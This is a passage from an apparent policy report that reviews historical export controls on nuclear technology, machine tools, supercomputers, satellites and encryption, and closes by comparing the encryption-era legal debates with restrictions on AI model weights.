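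Alliances and lack of interest mainly affect how many countries try to build a bomb, whereas controls on technology mainly affect whether those attempts succeed. The evidence that alliances and lack of interest reduce attempts is strong. Miller lists 28 countries that built or inherited power reactors but never pursued a bomb, among them Japan, Finland, Sweden and both German states. Italy and Sweden even developed centrifuges, according to MIT News. Kemp thinks countries like these usually value their ties with the United States and the rest of the world more than a weapon, especially when nobody is threatening them. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) cite research by Bleek and Lorber supporting the idea that a nuclear ally's promise of protection makes a country less likely to want its own bomb.

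These causes are hard to separate completely. South Korea and Taiwan both had weapons programmes and depended on American protection, so Washington could threaten to withdraw that protection as well as their nuclear supplies. A supplier that did not also protect them would have had much less leverage.

### Whether civilian aid spread the bomb

Atoms for Peace may have made proliferation worse if the civilian technology it shared gave countries the means to build weapons. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested this using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He finds that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists. Brown and Kaplow, cited by Gartzke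 and Kroenig, find that the IAEA's technical assistance raises the chance of proliferation.

Fuhrmann's findings are hard to interpret because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian nuclear help. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to the findings in *Correspondence*. Kroenig's own work points to the narrower danger of countries receiving enrichment or reprocessing technology or bomb designs.

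Miller asked a different question, whether countries with nuclear power stations were more likely to seek weapons. He compared how often countries started a weapons programme in a given year between 1954 and 2000:

| Countries in that year | Chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|
| With a working power reactor | 0.17% |
| Without one | 0.25% |
| With a power reactor working or under construction | 0.51% |
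| With neither | 0.20% |

The second comparison is weak evidence against nuclear power because the 0.51 per cent represents only about four weapons programmes. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. When Miller allowed for wealth and industry, the remaining effect was small and he couldn't distinguish it from zero. Industrial capacity was a far stronger predictor and multiplied the odds of starting a weapons programme by about seven. Among countries that tried to build a bomb, four of nine with a nuclear energy programme succeeded, compared with three of eight without one.

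These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect. They also don't refute Fuhrmann, because he counted many kinds of assistance and Miller counted only power reactors. India's bomb material came from a research reactor, which Miller leaves out on purpose. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a power reactor.

Miller attributes his result partly to controls. He accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also attracts inspectors and spies and makes a country vulnerable to sanctions. A country that depends on foreign fuel has much to lose if its suppliers catch it building a weapon. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers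 Group.

This suggests that power reactors are fairly safe to sell if they come with safeguards and depend on foreign fuel, while research reactors and help with enrichment or reprocessing are riskier. But Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) finds that countries gave nuclear help mainly for strategic reasons, and that concern about proliferation did little to explain who received it.

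### What the controls cost

Exporters lost business and quarrelled with their allies. The United States and West Germany argued in the 1970s over a German sale to Brazil. The 1978 American law also applied to existing customers, so the United States stopped fuelling the power station it had built for India at Tarapur, and France took over the supply. Miller notes that America's position in the nuclear market has declined substantially, although controls are only one possible cause, since nuclear power has also become expensive compared with natural gas.

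Giving up enrichment costs a buyer little money but makes it less independent. Physics Today calculates that even if a country paid three times the market price to enrich its own uranium, its nuclear electricity would cost less than 10 per cent more. A government that fears losing its fuel supply might consider enrichment cheap insurance. The United Arab Emirates agreed to forgo enrichment in a 2009 deal with Washington, and Taiwan later accepted the same condition. Nonproliferation experts called this the "Gold Standard", but according to Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, the State Department seemed keen to disown the term.

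The resentment among countries without nuclear weapons may be harder to repair than the lost trade. Wood, Glaser and Kemp wrote in 2008 that none of the original nuclear powers had disarmed, that less help had arrived than expected, and that many states had grown tired of giving up rights for nonproliferation. Since then, agreements limiting the largest arsenals have ended without replacements, according to the Quincy Institute.

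The treatment of India added to the grievance. In 2008, as NTI notes, the United States completed a nuclear trade deal with India that required an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, could now buy reactors from its members without joining the treaty or giving up its bombs.

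## Cold War controls on machine tools, computers and satellites

The United States and its allies also spent decades restricting machine tools, computers and communications satellites. These goods had many more legitimate buyers than centrifuges, which few people outside the nuclear industry want, because ordinary businesses used them. Computers improved so quickly that a limit on them could be out of date within a year.

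### How CoCom worked

In the early 1950s, NATO's governments decided to rely on better weapons rather than match the Soviet bloc's numbers of soldiers and tanks. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) calls this strategy a "force multiplier". It depended on keeping the technology behind those weapons from the Soviet bloc. The governments used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to restrict that technology. The United States and its allies had set up CoCom in 1949. It met in Paris and eventually had 17 members, which were Japan, Australia and most of NATO.

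CoCom's members kept three lists of controlled goods, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods, according to The IT Law Wiki. CoCom had no treaty or inspectors, and each government enforced the lists under its own law. For example, a French company that wanted to sell a listed machine tool to a Soviet truck factory had to apply to the French government, which could refuse. If the government favoured the sale, it asked the committee for an exception, which any other member could block.

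In a declassified analysis, the CIA observed that this unanimity rule strengthened CoCom when members agreed, but let a single government obstruct it when members' security and trade interests diverged. The agency thought CoCom's greatest weakness was perhaps its reliance on exporters to report themselves. A company that lied about its product could avoid the committee.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

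CoCom's rules barred members from selling the Soviet Union large milling machines that move along several axes at once under computer control. Shipyards need these machines to cut smoother, more precisely shaped blades for submarine propellers. Such blades produce fewer of the bubbles that cause much of a propeller's noise as they form and collapse.

The Soviet Union began looking for machine tools restricted by CoCom in 1980. Its buyer was Tekmashimport, a trading organisation that King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* links to the KGB. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, wanted the $17 million contract. It colluded with the Norwegian state-owned arms maker Kongsberg to get around the export rules, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Kongsberg supplied the computer controls, and Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it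 was exporting a simpler model that CoCom allowed.

CoCom heard about the sale only in December 1985, from a former employee of the trading company that handled it. By the time the police made arrests, the three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the eight machines had passed. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives in 1988, but only for the parts and software they sent afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Congress banned Toshiba Machine's products from the US market for three years.

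The sale was part of a wider trade. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that Norwegian police had found that French, British, Italian and West German firms sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. Many of the machines went to military plants.

The damage caused by the illegal sale is harder to establish than the sale itself. A White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1987) called the diversion serious and linked it to the Soviet programme to quiet submarines. Toshiba replied that the Soviets already had similar French equipment (Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*). The claim was self-serving, but the Norwegian findings made it more believable. Soviet submarines had also begun to get quieter in the late 1970s, before the Toshiba machines arrived, and Moscow had a spy in the US Navy, John Walker, who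 could tell it how easily the Americans were tracking its submarines. The machines probably helped make later submarines quieter, but nobody has shown publicly by how much.

Still, the Soviet Union went to considerable trouble to buy them, which suggests that it couldn't easily make its own. The rule therefore restricted something valuable, and CoCom's weakness was in enforcing it.

### The argument over the cost

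In 1987, a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that strict controls had cost American technology firms $9.3 billion in sales in 1985 and reduced US employment by 188,000 jobs, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff, chaired the panel, whose members included a former defence secretary. It also found that the controls had not significantly improved national security and were increasingly damaging relations with allies. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reports that the panel wanted Washington to ease its controls to match those of its NATO allies and to end the Pentagon's effective veto over sales. According to *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls*, the panel insisted that it was not recommending a greater flow of technology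 to the East.

Richard Perle, the assistant defence secretary whose office oversaw the controls, denounced the study. In support of strict controls, the Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cites a 1985 Pentagon estimate that Soviet use of Western technology cost Western defence budgets $20 billion to $50 billion a year.

It would be a mistake to subtract one figure from the other. The Pentagon was estimating the harm from technology that the Soviet Union obtained despite the controls, some of it through spies, so its figure doesn't show how much harm the controls prevented. The panel's figure measures lost sales, which are larger than the loss to the economy. As Elwell (2000), in *Export Controls*, explains, the workers and factories that would have made the lost exports can make something else, though less profitably. Studies of other trade barriers led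 him to put the true loss at between 5 and 35 per cent of the lost sales. Applied to the panel's estimate, that gives

0.05 × $9.3 billion ≈ $0.5 billion and 0.35 × $9.3 billion ≈ $3.3 billion.

Even the higher figure was less than a tenth of one per cent of American output in 1985. It leaves out any harm to innovation, which could build up if companies that lost foreign customers spent less on research. Elwell is sceptical that this would slow the whole economy, because American output per head had grown at a steady 1.8 per cent a year for 125 years while trade policy changed repeatedly, but a national average can hide serious damage to one industry.

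There is no comparable figure for the benefit. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) cites the "woeful state" of Soviet-bloc technology after the Cold War as evidence that CoCom had worked. The Soviet economy was also bad at spreading its own inventions, as Ding argues, so its technology would have lagged somewhat even without an embargo.

### Limits that computers outgrew

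Until the mid-1980s, the United States required approval for almost any computer going to a communist country. In 1985, it lifted controls on the first personal computers because manufacturers around the world were making millions of them. It then concentrated on the most powerful machines, which from 1991 it defined by a score calculated from a computer's hardware, in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops).

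The limit first applied to supercomputers in general. In January 1996, the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers, much as the AI Diffusion Rule later sorted them into three. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licences, while countries such as Iran could buy almost nothing. The third tier included China, Russia, India, Israel and about 46 others, where civilian buyers could get more powerful computers than military buyers could.

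| Agreed or announced | Licence needed above (Mtops) |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 (third tier, civilian buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (same) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 (same) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 (third tier, all buyers) |
| January 2001 | 85,000 (same) |
| January 2002 | 190,000 (same) |

The limit rose by a factor of

190,000 ÷ 195 ≈ 970,

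or about ten doublings in under eleven years.

Ordinary computers were forcing the changes. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, compared new processors with the limits then in force. The licence limit for military buyers in the third tier was still 2,000 Mtops, and a single Motorola G4, the chip in Apple's new desktop computer, scored 2,469. Eight Intel Xeon processors in one machine scored 8,983, above the old civilian limit of 7,000.

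Congress made it harder for export controls to keep up with faster computers. A 1997 law required exporters to give ten days' notice before sending a computer above 2,000 Mtops to a third-tier country. The president could raise that threshold only after justifying the change to Congress and waiting six months. At the pace shown in the table, computers could improve by about a third during the wait.

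### A test for setting the limit

The 1996 limits drew on a study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. In that study, *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that controls on powerful computers make sense only if some important military uses require such computers, hostile countries are capable of pursuing those uses, and governments can control who gets the machines.

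They turned these conditions into a range for the limit. Let L be the performance of the best computer that a hostile country can get anyway, whether it builds the machine itself or buys one that nobody can keep track of. Let U be the lowest performance, above L, that an important military use needs. A sensible limit T satisfies

L ≤ T < U.

If the limit is below L, officials spend time trying to control computers that they cannot keep from anyone determined to have them. If it is at U or higher, they allow unrestricted export of a computer that makes a dangerous use possible.

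To find L, Goodman and colleagues looked at how hard computers were to keep track of. Traditional supercomputers were huge and few, and the manufacturer installed and maintained each one. But Silicon Graphics had sold thousands of its Challenge machines, many through dealers. A customer could buy a small version below the limit and later add processors without telling the company. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such a model became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, when owners began to resell it.

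To find U, they asked military users for the smallest computer that would do each job. A coarse global weather forecast ran on a 200-Mtops workstation, but the detailed forecasts the armed forces wanted needed more than 10,000 Mtops. Several uses in radar and underwater listening needed between 7,000 and 8,000. Many other uses, including most computing for nuclear weapons design, were already beyond control. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a computer rated at 958 Mtops.

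With these numbers, the test gives the following ranges:

| Year | L (Mtops) | Next group of military uses (Mtops) | Room for a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | 7,000 | 2,800 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | 7,000 | 2,200 |
| 1997 | 7,600 | 10,000 | 2,400 |
| Before 2000 | More than 16,000 | Both groups already passed | Depends on more demanding uses |

The civilian limit of 7,000 was at the top of the range for 1996. It allowed as much trade as possible while staying just below the performance needed for the first group of military uses. By the study's forecast, the limit would be obsolete within about a year, but the administration kept it until July 1999.

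The limit of 2,000 for military buyers failed the test from the start because it was less than half of L. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that officials could not explain how they had chosen it. The limit had some use as a legal rule because it made sellers responsible for turning away known weapons laboratories. When a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 computers, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move the computers to a commercial centre.

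### Was L really that high?

GAO thought the 1995 study had not proved its central claim. Goodman and colleagues had never measured what it would cost to keep track of the computers they called uncontrollable, and they suggested that tracking might become difficult at anywhere from 200 machines to several thousand. They also hadn't assessed what hostile countries could do with the computers, because the government didn't collect the data systematically. GAO found that American firms dominated the market and that the other main producers, Japan, Germany and Britain, had similar controls. It concluded that third-tier countries couldn't readily buy computers above 2,000 Mtops from non-American companies without restrictions.

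This criticism implies that a control can fail in two ways. A foreign competitor can sell the product, or the controlling country's own companies can sell so many that some are inevitably diverted. GAO had good evidence that the first was not happening. Goodman and colleagues worried mainly about the second, and had a plausible account of it but little data. Agencies gave GAO no evidence that any country of concern had secretly upgraded an American computer past the limit.

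Events soon supported the study. Engineers learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that worked on a single problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 Mtops, when the limit was 28,000. It called controlling individual machines ineffective. One of its examples was in India, a third-tier country.

Even so, a cluster with a score of 70,000 Mtops was not equivalent to a supercomputer with the same score. The processors in a cluster exchanged data slowly, which was a serious handicap unless each could work independently. In one weather test that Goodman and colleagues describe, a cluster of up to 16 workstations took four times as long as a single processor of an older Cray supercomputer, and adding workstations beyond eight helped little. Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that clusters were also harder to run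 than to build. The Mtops score did not account for most of these problems, so it exaggerated what a buyer could do with a cluster of ordinary machines.

The administration could also set the limit too high. It reportedly raised the limit to 190,000 in 2002 because it expected servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would reach that score, to become widely available. GAO later found, according to IT World Canada, that they had not, and that only one of ten companies surveyed had such a server.

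Goodman, Wolcott and Homer judged in a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), that the controls were still viable but much weaker. Powerful computers had plenty of military uses, but it was getting hard to find one that was extremely important, that a hostile country would pursue effectively, and that would be severely delayed without computers whose export could still be controlled. The closest case came from a 1998 Energy Department study, described by GAO, which found that powerful computers would help China's nuclear weapons programme most, particularly if a test ban forced China to rely on simulation.

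As the United States loosened its controls, they became less of a burden on exporters. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997. By 2004, applications to send computer equipment, technology and software to China were worth $35 million, while American exports of computers and components to China came to $780 million. The government still had to inspect computers already shipped, which could confirm where a computer was but not what its owner used it for, and by January 2002 about 700 inspections were overdue.

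### Satellites on the munitions list

In the 1990s, American satellite companies could launch cheaply on Chinese rockets. Several of the rockets failed, and engineers from two American companies, Loral and Hughes, helped investigate why. Advice that makes a satellite launcher more reliable can also make a missile more reliable. In 1998, the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether the companies had passed technology to China. That October, before the committee had finished, Congress passed a law moving commercial satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's dual-use list to the State Department's munitions list, effective March 1999.

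Congress had China in mind, but the law covered sales to every country. Under the Commerce rules, a foreign company could usually resell a product that contained only a small share of American parts. The munitions rules, known as ITAR, had no such allowance, so one American component could bring a whole French satellite under American control, and the US government would not allow that satellite to launch on a Chinese rocket. American companies needed approval even to discuss technical details with a foreign customer. Bigelow Aerospace, which launched a test module from Russia in 2006, had to post guards over a metal stand that its lawyer compared to a coffee table.

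The French-led manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded by designing satellites without American parts and selling them as "ITAR-free". China launched one, Chinasat 6B, in 2007. But the company sold only a handful, and it gave up the line around 2013 after American officials determined that some parts from the American supplier Aeroflex came under the munitions rules after all. European companies could also benefit when selling ordinary satellites, because a buyer in Brazil or Indonesia could choose one to avoid some of the American paperwork.

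American companies' share of the world's satellite-manufacturing revenue fell from a little over 60 per cent in the late 1990s to around 40 per cent in the following decade. For commercial satellites alone, their share fell more steeply, from about three-quarters in 1995 to about a quarter in 2005. The industry blamed the munitions rules, and in 2012 its trade association estimated the lost revenue between 1999 and 2009 at $21 billion.

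The rules probably caused only part of the fall. The late 1990s were an exceptional peak, when American companies were building dozens of satellites for the Iridium and Globalstar telephone networks. Both networks went bankrupt, and the collapse of telecommunications shares after 2000 reduced orders everywhere. European manufacturers had also merged and improved. The market was also so small that a few decisions could look like a trend. When customers order about 20 large commercial satellites a year, each order is worth five percentage points of market share.

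A government survey in 2007 allows a rough check. American space companies attributed about $600 million a year in lost foreign sales to the munitions rules, plus some $50 million in compliance costs. If world satellite manufacturing was worth about $10 billion a year, a fall of 20 percentage points amounted to $2 billion, and the reported losses would explain

0.6 ÷ 2 = 30 per cent

of it. The companies had reason to exaggerate, but they couldn't count customers who never asked them for a price. The rules probably did real harm without being the main cause of the decline. Small suppliers suffered most, since they had fewer lawyers and their parts were the easiest for a European manufacturer to replace.

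The law achieved its immediate aim of keeping American satellites off Chinese rockets. It is less clear that this slowed China's missile programme. Long March rockets had no outright launch failure between late 1996 and 2011, so they became reliable without further American help, though perhaps partly because of earlier help.

In 2012, the Defense and State departments advised Congress that most communications satellites could safely return to the Commerce list. A law signed in January 2013 allowed the move, and the new rules took effect in 2014. The United States kept the ban on exports to China and on launches there, but stopped treating sales of these satellites to countries such as Canada as arms deals.

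### Why the supercomputer accord held

The most successful of these controls, on supercomputers, was also among the narrowest. In 1984, the United States and Japan, which together made nearly all the world's supercomputers, agreed to coordinate sales to other countries. For its first seven years, the agreement covered only about ten models. Buyers in riskier countries had to accept safeguards, which could include round-the-clock surveillance and software that recorded the computer's activity. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which a hostile country covertly obtained and used a Western high-performance computer during the Cold War.

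The accord worked while two governments could cover almost every seller and each machine needed its maker's engineers. Advances in computing weakened it more than disagreement between the allies did. By agreeing on a limit, the two governments could keep out a foreign competitor, but they couldn't stop desktop computers from reaching that limit. In 1993, Washington wanted to raise it to 2,000 Mtops and Japan would go no higher than 1,500, but by then workstation manufacturers were finding that their new models legally counted as supercomputers.

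Machine tools were hard to control because companies in at least six countries had equipment or control systems that the Soviet Union wanted, and each government had to police its own companies. This required a shared sense of danger, which weakened when the Soviet Union collapsed. CoCom's members could no longer agree on which countries to restrict, and they closed it on 31 March 1994. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, members report their sales and refusals to one another but cannot veto each other's sales. If one government refuses a sale, a company in another member country may still make it.

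## Export controls on encryption software

In the 1990s, the United States tried to control encryption software with the same kind of export licensing it used for supercomputers and machine tools. Customs officers can count those machines as they cross a border, but anyone can copy software for free and send it abroad over a telephone line.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Because codebreaking had been so valuable in the Second World War, the US government later put encryption on its munitions list, along with tanks and missiles. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, largely controlled both encryption policy and knowledge about encryption until the 1970s, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Then businesses began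 to need encryption too. The government published a standard method for them, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and university researchers published their own methods.

Intelligence officials knew they couldn't keep strong encryption from spreading forever. The National Research Council report concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread and to let the government examine and influence commercial products, since a company had to show the government its software before exporting it.

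### A text as a munition

The rules didn't define what counted as exporting a file. If someone in Boston put a program on the internet and someone in Berlin downloaded it, either of them might have been the exporter. The committee found no formal answer. In a 1994 letter, the State Department seemed to accept that a person could post encryption software if the file or folder name changed every few minutes and a notice said it was only for people in the United States and Canada.

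In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that let people who had never met exchange secret email. Someone else posted it on Usenet, an internet discussion system, and copies soon spread abroad. By 1993, Zimmermann was under criminal investigation for possible violations of the export laws. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then, PGP was one of the most widely used programs for encrypting email.

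The committee thought the government's concern was more reasonable than it looked. Two copies of PGP abroad would not harm American intelligence, but 20 million might. But the rules did not depend on the number of users, so officials could act only against the export itself.

In a second case, the engineer Philip Karn asked for a ruling on exporting Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which contained the code of working encryption programs, and the floppy disk of the same code that came with the American edition. The State Department allowed him to export the book but not the disk, which made the rules look absurd. The committee defended this too, arguing that typing in the code takes work and introduces mistakes, and that a policy of denial depends on many small obstacles. Typing does slow down each person who does it, but once one person has typed the code correctly, everyone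 else can copy the result. In 1997, European volunteers rebuilt PGP by scanning its code from printed books that had been legally exported from the United States.

### The 40-bit limit

The government had much more power over companies that sold software to millions of people. Under a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, these companies could export mass-market programs fairly easily if the encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. The committee found no technical reason for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

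A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used an $83,000 graphics computer to try about 830,000 keys a second. Trying them all would have taken

2⁴⁰ ÷ 830,000 ≈ 1.3 million seconds,

or about 15 days, and he found the right key in eight. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key, which Netscape was already offering in the American version of its web browser, takes

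2¹²⁸ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁸ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶

times as long to search. On the student's computer, that would be about 13 trillion trillion years. A machine a billion times faster would still need nearly a million times the age of the universe.

American law did not limit encryption sold at home, but export controls still weakened it. Netscape offered the strong version of its browser in shops and a 40-bit version online, where foreigners could download it. Most Americans downloaded the 40-bit version too, since it was easier to get. Other companies sold a single weak version everywhere to avoid the cost of supporting two. The FBI told the committee that export controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products within the United States.

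### The Clipper chip

In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which was designed to give people strong encryption for telephones while preserving the government's access to calls. The chip used 80-bit keys and had what Blue Owl Group's *From PGP To ChatGPT* calls a "backdoor" for law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

Each chip contained its own permanent key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy, an arrangement called key escrow. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing that call's key, encrypted with the permanent key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves of the permanent key, use them to decrypt the call's key, and listen.

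In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the Clipper chip without giving the police access. The receiving chip used a code of only 16 bits to check the block of data that let police decrypt the call, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, on average after about 65,000 attempts. The two chips would then encrypt the call normally, but the block would be useless to the police. Few people bought Clipper telephones, and foreign customers had little reason to buy one designed to let American agencies listen in.

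The administration kept trying to use export rules to encourage key escrow. In 1995, it proposed making software with 64-bit keys easier to export if someone held copies of the keys for the authorities. The committee opposed promoting escrow aggressively at that stage, though it supported some pilot projects, according to Tech Monitor.

### Lost sales and delayed encryption

Industry groups produced very different estimates of what the controls cost:

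| Sponsor | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| National Computer Security Association, cited by the Software Publishers Association | $160 million | Known losses in 1993 |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | $6 billion to $9 billion | Revenue "at risk" |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $3 billion to $6 billion | Possible yearly loss on encryption products by 2000 |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $30 billion to $60 billion | Possible yearly loss on the computer systems sold with them |

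The estimates range widely mainly because few people buy encryption by itself. If a foreign bank rejects a $10 million computer system because its encryption is weak, the loss could be counted as the full $10 million or only the value of the small part that encrypts. It's also hard to know why a customer went elsewhere. The committee could not estimate the affected market to within a factor of 100. It settled on a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year and expected that figure to grow.

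Officials had a reasonable case that the controls were working. Much of the foreign traffic that American agencies intercepted was still unencrypted, and American companies dominated the world software market. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose software with built-in encryption from a foreign manufacturer. Critics pointed to a survey by Trusted Information Systems that had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, but most of the foreign ones were separate programs that a user had to find, install and learn. The committee read the brochures and manuals for some of these foreign products and found basic mistakes. One British product accepted keys of a single character.

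This distinction explains how the controls could help intelligence agencies even though they failed to stop PGP. A careful spy could get strong encryption in 1991, but most people use whatever comes with their software, and a few American companies decided what that was. The committee agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption around the world. It couldn't tell by how much, because Americans, who could legally buy any encryption, rarely used it either. Major powers made their own ciphers, so the benefit must have come largely from less careful targets, such as smaller governments, companies and criminals.

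Only classified records could show how valuable those intercepts were. Thirteen of the sixteen members of the National Research Council committee had security clearances, and they still joined in recommending that the government relax the controls. The committee's report recommended making products that used DES, with its 56-bit keys, easy to export, while keeping some limits to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adjust.

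The committee thought DES would probably be good enough for most purposes for another decade. The student's computer would have needed about 2,750 years to search the DES keys. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days. A limit set as a fixed number was soon out of date, as had happened with the computer limits.

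### *Bernstein* and the end of most controls

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle partly to make fun of the export rules. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short value that can't practically be reversed. Snuffle showed how to turn a hash function into an encryption system. Its code took up fewer than four printed pages and couldn't encrypt anything on its own because it left out the hash function. The State Department still told him he would need a licence to publish the code, a paper about it or instructions in English. After he sued in 1995, the department dropped its claim to control the paper.

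Bernstein argued that code was speech, protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three appeal judges ruled for him, reasoning that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did rather than what it expressed. The majority answered that speech doesn't lose its protection merely because it has a function.

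The ruling was narrower than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. The majority said much software is not expressive, and gave no opinion on object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer runs. They also relied heavily on defects in the licensing system, which allowed officials to refuse permission on vague grounds, set no firm deadline once an application reached the president, and gave applicants no right to go to court. The dissenting judge thought exporting encryption code was more like conduct than speech, because most people want the code to encrypt things, not to discuss it.

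The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but that panel never ruled. The government had been changing the rules since late 1996, when President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department. The department let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop systems for recovering keys. It later dropped that condition and allowed stronger encryption for online merchants, insurers and health organisations. In January 2000, it let companies export mass-market products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review. It also let people publish source code online if they notified the government.

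*Bernstein* probably helped, but the relaxation began more than two years before the appeal ruling. Companies had lobbied throughout, and the growth of online shopping had given millions of ordinary customers a reason to want secure connections.

### FREAK and Logjam

The weak encryption remained in use long after the rules changed. The 1992 agreement also limited the keys used to set up a shared secret between two computers at the start of a connection. These work differently from the keys described above and must be much longer to be safe, but exported software could use only 512 bits. Web servers had to support these "export-grade" keys so that foreign browsers could connect. After 2000, many operators left the option on, since modern browsers didn't request it and it seemed harmless.

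In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK. If a customer logged in to a bank over a café's wireless network, an attacker on the same network could intercept the browser's opening message and change it to ask for export-grade encryption. The bank's server would send a 512-bit key, and because of a bug, the browser would accept it without having requested it. The attacker could work out the matching secret in several hours, using about $100 of rented computing power. Many servers kept the same export key until someone restarted them, so the attacker could do this work in advance and then read or alter each customer's connection. More than a third of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted were vulnerable, including the one hosting the NSA's public website.

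Logjam, announced two months later, used a similar trick on another method of agreeing on keys, and it needed no bug in the browser. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers needed about a minute to break any connection that used it.

Nobody has shown that criminals used either attack widely, and companies share the blame for leaving the weak option in place for fifteen years after they stopped needing it. But no lost-sales estimate from the 1990s included this security risk. Repealing the rule couldn't remove the weakness that the government had required companies to add to a shared system.

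### The precedent and model weights

In June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models, ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* compared the decision with the old controls on encryption. Advocates of open models had already made a legal argument based on *Bernstein*. The digital-rights group CDT (2024), for example, advised the government that the First Amendment might require it to tailor any rules on open models.

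Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. The *Bernstein* judges stressed that programmers read source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that weights are billions of numbers, which even an expert can't understand without running the model or analysing it by computer. That makes them more like object code, which the *Bernstein* ruling did not cover. He adds that the *Bernstein* opinion was withdrawn and has no legal force, though later courts have followed some of its reasoning. One of those courts accepted that code for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* likewise argues that a government may restrict weights because of the dangerous things they enable.

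Another article in Lawfare, however, contends that language models have a clear claim to count as pure speech because of how developers make them and what they contain. Rozenshtein himself accepts that a restriction could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all. He thought in 2024 that this rarely mattered for weights, because most people could use hosted models instead. That argument is weaker if the government can restrict hosted access too.

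The procedural part of *Bernstein* may be more useful than the argument about expression. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights, yet they describe limits on releasing open models as a "prior restraint", meaning a requirement to get permission before publishing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections. Judging by *Bernstein*, those would include clear criteria, firm deadlines and prompt access to a court. American export law still exempts most licensing decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a licensing requirement for publishing weights would have one of the defects the judges condemned.

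The practical comparison is weaker because encryption mainly protects the person using it. When a criminal encrypts a message, the police lose information, but the program doesn't attack anyone. A capable AI model can find a security flaw, write the code to exploit it and carry out much of the break-in. Withholding such a model from an attacker may therefore protect other people directly, which weak encryption never did. But the same model can help a hospital find and fix its own flaws, so refusing the hospital access leaves it exposed, much like the users of 40-bit browsers.

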